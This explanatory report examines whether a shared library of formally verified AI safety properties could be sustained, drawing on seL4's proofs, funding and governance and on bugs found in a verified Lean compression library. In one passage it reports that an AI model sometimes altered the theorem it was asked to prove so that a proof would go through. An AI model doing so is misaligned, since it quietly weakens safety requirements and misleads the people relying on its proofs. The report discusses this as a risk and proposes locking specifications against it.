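Verified systems have done well against real attackers. In HACMS, a US defence programme, professional hackers attacked vehicles running verified software that included the seL4 kernel. One of the vehicles was a helicopter with people on board. The verified components withstood the attacks. A proof also comes with assumptions that people can write down and examine one by one, whereas a successful test leaves most of its assumptions unstated.

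For now, the objections seem decisive against a general guarantee that an AI assistant will do no harm, because nobody has the model or the specification it would require. They are much weaker against a verified sandbox, which interacts mostly with other software. ARIA gave different reasons for its change of direction, but it ended up concentrating on the area where these objections are weakest.

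### A verified program with two bugs

Even for ordinary software, "verified" can mean less than it seems to. The program that kirancodes tested in April 2026 is a good example. It was lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) credits it to Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, who used about 660 sessions of Claude Code over two months. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes),

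decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem holds for every possible input of that size, which no set of tests could establish. On its own, though, it is a weak specification, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that the program compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way. The developers also proved other theorems about the compression format.

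kirancodes had an AI agent look for bugs in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours, which tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, but found two bugs elsewhere.

One was in the part that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program didn't check this figure, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed. The developers had proved nothing about this part, so it had no specification.

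The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result was 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. This affected every version of Lean 4 until then. In the terms used here, the model was wrong, because the proofs assumed that the runtime handled memory correctly.

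Both bugs were outside the proofs, so some software engineers thought it unfair to describe them as bugs in a verified program. They are right that no theorem was false. But users run the whole program, and the unproved parts can still crash their computers, so a safety library would have to record exactly which parts each proof covers.

The two bugs need different remedies. For the runtime, somebody has to extend the proofs to lower layers or use a runtime that others have verified. Verifying more code with the same theorems would not have helped with the archive reader, because nobody had written down what it must not do. A suitable specification would have been short:

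memory reserved ≤ k × size of the file, for some fixed number k

Real archives can expand a great deal, so a reader that unpacks everything into memory would need a more careful rule. But almost every program that opens files from strangers needs some limit of this kind. A shared library could supply one, along with other requirements learned from past failures. Developers could then start from a list of things to prove instead of thinking of each one themselves.

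## Whether a safety library could be sustained

Developers could rely on such a list only if somebody kept it correct for as long as their systems used it. The argument that people could sustain a library of verified safety properties has six premises:

1. Several parties need the same safety definitions and proofs.
2. Those definitions stay useful long enough to repay the effort of reviewing them.
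3. Enough people can judge both the formal code and the safety claim.
4. Someone pays for upkeep as long as systems rely on the library.
5. Users learn of errors and act on them.
6. AI labour lowers the cost without lowering reliability.

A well-funded library could manage without cheap AI labour, but it would still be dangerous if its users never heard about errors.

Nobody has run a library like this for long enough to test the argument. The nearest precedent is seL4, the verified operating-system kernel mentioned earlier. An operating-system kernel, unlike a proof assistant's kernel, is the program that controls a computer's hardware and what every other program may do.

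### What people have proved about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, so it does as little as possible and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Its developers completed the main proof in Isabelle in 2009. The theorem, which they call functional correctness, is that seL4's C code does exactly what its formal specification describes and nothing more. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, further proofs for some configurations show that the machine code matches the C code. Others show that a program running on seL4 can't change or read data without permission, or cut off another program's access to resources.

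The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for these theorems to apply to a real machine. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or don't misbehave.
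- For the proof that secrets don't leak, information travels only through channels in the model. The developers know that this is false, because a program can also leak information through the time it takes to do something.

The foundation considers these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof.

The original version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created it. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed earlier, that would cost $5 million today.

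The work needed to update seL4's proof depends heavily on the change. In their original 2009 paper, the developers reported that a new system call built from existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke properties that proofs throughout the system relied on, and verifying seL4 again took about a person-year.

### How seL4 lost its main sponsor

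CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, employed most of the Trustworthy Systems group. In May 2021 it decided to disband the group and move its staff to AI projects or let them go. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* quotes a spokesperson who called the group's field "a mature area of technology" that was "now well supported outside the organisation".

Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, disagreed in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021). Nobody had yet verified seL4 for multicore processors or proved that it could prevent timing leaks. The US Air Force was helping to pay for the work on timing, and CSIRO returned the Air Force's money. Heiser's university, UNSW Sydney, then supported the group for six months, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*.

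The group had already shrunk from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later and 22 in January 2022 (Heiser 2022, *The seL4 Foundation*). Nine of those 22 were new. Heiser counted ten former members who had moved into the wider seL4 community and ten who had left it.

seL4 also had a second home by then. Its developers had launched the seL4 Foundation in 2020 to coordinate development, raise money and keep claims about verification clear, according to CSIRO’s Data61's *seL4 developers launch open source foundation*. Before CSIRO's decision the foundation was tiny. A budget from the seL4 Foundation (2021) shows $16,380 in membership fees for its first year. By June, two organisations had applied for the most expensive type of membership, according to minutes from the seL4 Foundation (2021). Later budgets from the seL4 Foundation (2022) and the seL4 Foundation (2023), and the seL4 Foundation's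 *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025), show a sharp rise followed by a fall.

| Period | Income |
|---|---|
| Year to March 2021 | $16,380 in membership fees |
| April to December 2021 | $417,008 |
| January to early April 2022 | $405,633 |
| January to 23 August 2023 | $151,363 in confirmed membership fees |
| 2025 (forecast) | $250,250 in membership fees, $48,439 from the annual conference |

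The foundation planned to spend $453,600 in 2025, about $155,000 more than that year's income, and covered the difference from its savings. The largest item was $200,000 for contractors who help users, review changes and extend the proofs to machine code. At the salary cost used earlier, that pays for one full-time person.

Governments pay for much of the proof work. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 12th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025), which cover a meeting in October 2024, credit a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, with extending the proofs to more hardware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was funding work on multicore verification at UNSW and at Proofcraft, a company where two of seL4's founders work.

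This support has produced results. June Andronick, the seL4 Foundation's chief executive, reported in her 2024 *seL4 Foundation Update* that 15 of 24 supported Arm platforms had proofs, and in her next *seL4 Foundation Update* that all of them did. Apple joined the foundation in 2024, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has cars on the road that use seL4. According to the foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, researchers were still working on the proofs about timing and still comparing designs for multicore processors, both of which were on Heiser's list of problems in 2021.

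seL4 shows that a verified system can continue after losing its main sponsor, but it is small and had government customers who wanted it to survive. A library with hundreds of unrelated safety properties might not have a customer for each one.

### Shared need

seL4's users build very different products, including cars, satellites and robots. All of them need to stop one faulty or hijacked program from damaging the rest of the system, so they can rely on the same theorems. The founders' argument in *The seL4 Foundation what and why* (2020) was that, without an organisation to coordinate the work, every adopter would have to build the missing tools and components again.

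AI developers have a similar need, since many run agents that must not escape a sandbox. If verifying a sandbox takes 25 person-years, as verifying seL4 did, five developers working separately would need 125 person-years in total. If they shared one verified sandbox and each took three person-years to adapt it, they would need 40.

However, developers use different infrastructure, and a proof about one company's sandbox doesn't apply to another's code. A company may also refuse to publish details of its defences. These are good reasons to doubt that developers will share many finished proofs. They matter less for specifications and for the layers underneath, where developers gain little by being different. In its founding principles, the seL4 Foundation already asks competitors to work together and board members not to exclude one another for competitive reasons.

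The premise is therefore plausible for software around an AI system, but much less plausible for a property of one company's neural network, because usually only that company needs the proof.

### How long the definitions stay useful

Mathematical theorems don't go out of date, but companies replace AI models within months, and a proof that one network is robust doesn't apply to its successor.

If experts need 100 hours to review a definition properly, and each project saves ten hours by reusing it, ten uses make up for the time spent on review. At one new project a month, that takes ten months. A definition tied to a kind of model that developers abandon after six months would never save as much time as its review took, while a definition of file permissions could keep saving time for decades.

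Even definitions about ordinary software can become outdated. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, showed that attackers could use timing to steal secrets from common processors. seL4's theorem about secrets remained true, but it covered less of what a security engineer would want "confidential" to mean.

seL4's developers have responded by adding to their definitions instead of starting again. For example, Proofcraft recently extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. Some data there can stay in the processor when it switches from one program to another, so the developers needed new proof techniques, but they kept the three security properties. The work on timing caused many breakages in existing proofs until researchers found a different way to verify one part of it.

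A library can also keep the parts that change fastest outside its proofs. Philipp Scholl of the engineering company ABB described a control system built on seL4 in which engineers can update ordinary software without disturbing the certified safety functions. An AI model could be one of the replaceable parts. The premise then holds for definitions that don't mention the model, though many of the properties people most want to verify involve it.

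### Who can judge a safety claim

A reviewer of a safety property has to understand both the formal language and the system it describes. Fidelity is already hard to judge in mathematics, as the errors in the Annals project showed.

Safety reviewers also need facts about the physical world. For example, a device driver's specification normally comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, but Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney points out that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's team therefore derives specifications from the hardware design, which it can do because its chip is open source. Reviewers of a commercial AI system may have no access to comparable information.

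Correct components can also combine into an unsafe system. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official who worked on formal methods, told seL4's users that a system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. A reviewer who approves a sandbox and a permission system separately hasn't necessarily shown that they are safe together.

Few people have both kinds of knowledge, and AI companies can hire many of them. Those who remain independent have little reason to do reviews. A mathematician can gain credit among colleagues for adding a theorem to a library, but an engineer who checks a company's specification may not be allowed to publish anything. Managers are most likely to notice the engineer's review if it delays a product.

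One answer is to divide the work between a formal-methods expert, who checks what the code states, and a security engineer, who checks whether that is the right requirement and whether the assumptions hold. The foundation's list of seL4's assumptions suits this approach because it is written for technical readers who know nothing about formal verification. The two reviewers would still have to understand each other well enough to notice a mismatch between the code and the requirement. This could work for a few dozen important definitions, but there is little reason to think it could work for the thousands that AI systems might produce.

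### Who keeps paying

Each company that benefits from a shared library would rather let others pay for it, as with Mathlib. A safety library also needs funding for as long as the systems that rely on it are in use. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, but members of the seL4 Foundation pay year by year.

CSIRO's decision suggests that success can make funding harder to get. Once seL4 worked well enough for real products, its main sponsor could describe it as finished, even though important proofs were missing. A sponsor of an AI safety library might reason the same way after a few successful years.

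New sponsors stepped in for seL4, but the group survived the first months on emergency money from a university. A library without such support could lose its experts before new sponsors arrived, so it would need savings. If the seL4 Foundation had kept losing $155,000 a year, the $379,520 it expected to have left at the end of 2025 would have lasted about two and a half years. The board decided instead to spend that money during 2026, while the foundation moved its legal home to Switzerland.

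Large AI companies could easily afford a safety library, since the six maintainers in the earlier estimate for Mathlib would cost $1.25 million a year. Getting the companies to commit for long enough is harder. A contract could require each company to keep paying until it has retired the last product that relies on the library. Sustaining the library is realistic under such a contract, but voluntary annual fees are a weak basis for it.

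### Whether users hear about errors

Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug on the day they heard about it, but each project still had to install the fix. A wrong safety specification is harder to deal with because a software update may not be enough. Users may have to change a product, tell their customers or switch a service off.

Because anyone can copy an open library, its maintainers don't know who uses it. Some of the users they do reach with a warning will have strong reasons to ignore it. If a company has told customers or a court that its system is "verified", it could be expensive to admit that the proof no longer supports that claim.

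The maintainers have some influence through the library's name, even if they can't control the code. The seL4 Foundation protects seL4's brand and publishes official releases, each with a clear statement of its verified properties. A safety library could likewise let anyone use its code, but allow only registered products to advertise a verified property. Companies that register would have to name a contact, respond to warnings and stop making the claim if the maintainers withdraw the result.

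The law may also help. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will require manufacturers of digital products to provide security updates and report certain incidents. A company could then face penalties for ignoring a warning about a vulnerability. But a flawed specification doesn't always create a known vulnerability, so the act wouldn't cover every error in a library. Without registration or a legal duty, this premise probably fails, and the failure would be hard to see from outside.

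### What AI labour changes

AI systems can now do a large share of the proof work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with Isabelle's tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. The developers of F*, a language for verified programs, report in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that agents can write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

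The saving is smaller than such percentages suggest, because the theorems left over are usually the hardest. If each of the remaining 22.4% takes people three times as long to prove as the average theorem among the others, AI saves about 54% of the human work on proofs. AI also doesn't save the time people spend deciding what to prove.

Using AI to lower the cost of proofs could make a library less reliable if the AI changes the statement it was asked to prove in order to get a proof, as GPT-5.6 sometimes did in the repair experiment. In a safety library, such a change could remove an essential requirement without anyone noticing.

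A good technical answer to this objection is to lock the specification and the assumptions before an agent starts. This suits much of the maintenance of seL4, because developers often change the code or its proof without changing the specification. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described a similar arrangement for building new systems on seL4, in which agents do much of the modelling, coding and verification, while people design the system and validate the properties.

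The premise is therefore well supported for proofs but unsupported for specifications, and people will have to read more specifications as proofs become easier to produce. A library that uses AI heavily will need fewer proof engineers but possibly more reviewers, who are already hard to find.

### Where formal proof already counts

Companies would have more reason to pay for a library if proofs helped them meet legal or technical standards. Some already recognise formal methods. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has seven levels of assurance. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. It doesn't require a proof about the code, so seL4's developers went beyond its requirements.

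In aviation, the DO-333 supplement allows developers to use formal analysis instead of reviews or tests as evidence for some requirements. For industrial safety systems, the IEC (2024), an international standards body, published a specification on the use of mathematical and logical techniques. Developers who follow it identify "assurance points", each consisting of two items, such as a program and its specification, and a provable property that connects them. The IEC doesn't certify products itself.

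The most important change under way is in the EU, where companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard under the Cyber Resilience Act are presumed to comply with the law. Andronick found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. A company that had proved its code free of memory errors would still have had to check for them with a weaker tool.

The drafters accepted three additions that Andronick proposed, for proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The April version, ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), requires manufacturers who rely on a proof of correctness to justify their tool and their specification, and to list every assumption in enough detail for somebody to check it on the real product. The draft offers such proofs as one option among many.

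These rules are not yet final. Public comments on a later version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), closed on 25 October. As of 11 November, no standard under the act had taken legal effect, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026). The draft covers operating systems, not AI models, so it would help a verified sandbox much more than a claim that a chatbot is harmless.

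Progress elsewhere has been slow partly because companies and authorities are waiting for each other to act. A panel at the 2026 seL4 conference discussed this "deadlock". Companies won't invest in formal verification without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require formal verification, and authorities won't require a technology they consider immature. A shared library could help break the deadlock by making proofs cheaper and regulators more familiar with them.

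Legal recognition also creates a danger, because companies that need a proof to enter a market will look for the easiest specification that qualifies, and a very weak one can be easy to prove. Mathematicians have less reason to do this, because a trivial theorem brings them little credit. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a specification is demanding enough, and that person should not work for the company seeking approval.

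### Three ways to organise it

A safety library could be part of an existing formal library, or it could belong to a foundation that AI developers fund or to a publicly funded body.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Work it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an existing library, such as CSLib | Reviewers, tools and users are already there | Maintainers have no duty to judge real products | General definitions and theorems |
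| Foundation funded by developers | It can hire quickly and knows what users need | Its funders benefit from lenient specifications | Upkeep of shared components |
| Publicly funded body | It doesn't depend on the companies it judges | Governments change their priorities | Approving specifications and withdrawing results |

The cheapest way to start would be to extend an existing library, for example by adding general definitions of permissions or isolation to CSLib. But volunteers who agreed to review computer science might not want to decide whether a commercial system is safe, or to face legal threats from its owner if they decide it isn't.

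A foundation could employ people for this, and the seL4 Foundation's membership fees are a useful model. They now range from 2,500 Swiss francs a year for the smallest companies to 100,000 for premium members. Five AI companies paying the top fee would provide more than the seL4 Foundation's whole budget for 2025. But each would provide a fifth of the money, which would make it awkward to reject a member's proof.

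The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, a US organisation, is trying something similar. It is building a curated collection of code with strong evidence of trustworthiness, along with tools and teaching materials, and hopes to support itself partly through training.

A public body would be less exposed to pressure from companies, but public funders also change their priorities. CSIRO moved its money from seL4 to AI, and ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme within two years. A government that wanted a lasting library would need to give it a legal mandate or an endowment, since an ordinary research budget is easy to redirect.

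Combining these options looks better than using any one alone. General definitions could go into CSLib, a foundation could maintain the shared components, and a public body could decide which specifications are good enough to support a safety claim. seL4 already has both a foundation and government funding, although no public authority approves its specification.

### Specifications, conflicts and withdrawals

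The people who set the specifications should include security engineers, formal-methods experts and representatives of those who would suffer if a system failed. Developers should be able to propose and criticise specifications, because they know the systems best, but they shouldn't be able to approve one that their own product has to meet.

seL4's records show how hard it is to avoid conflicts of interest in a small field. The 2025 budget marks several payments that would go to board members' own organisations, including $19,000 for infrastructure at UNSW and $46,200 for Andronick's work as chief executive. In October 2024 the board extended its three founders' seats until March 2030. All three declared a conflict and abstained, which left only two members at the meeting to decide.

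Disclosure and abstention are probably enough for the seL4 Foundation, which mostly coordinates work its members want, but they would not be enough for a body whose decisions could keep an AI product off the market. Most of that body's voting members should have no financial tie to a developer, even if this means recruiting experts takes longer.

It would also need a procedure for withdrawing a faulty result, which could work like this:

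1. Anyone can report a suspected error, in private if an attacker could exploit it.
2. Within a day, a duty reviewer decides whether to suspend the result. Suspension means that nobody may use it to support a new safety claim.
3. The library notifies every registered user.
4. Reviewers who did not approve the result find out what went wrong. A bug in the checker may affect many results, a wrong specification affects everyone who relied on it, and a false assumption may affect only certain machines.
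5. The library publishes the cause and the affected versions. It then restores, corrects or withdraws the result.
6. Registered users report what they have done about it. If they don't, they lose the right to advertise the property.

The old files should remain available with a clear warning, so that users can check whether they were affected. A quick suspension will sometimes be mistaken and cost an innocent company money. That is usually better than leaving a false guarantee in place, but the company might sue. The seL4 Foundation's revised budget for 2025 contained nothing for legal costs. A library that withdraws safety claims would need a legal fund or protection under the law before it published its first result.
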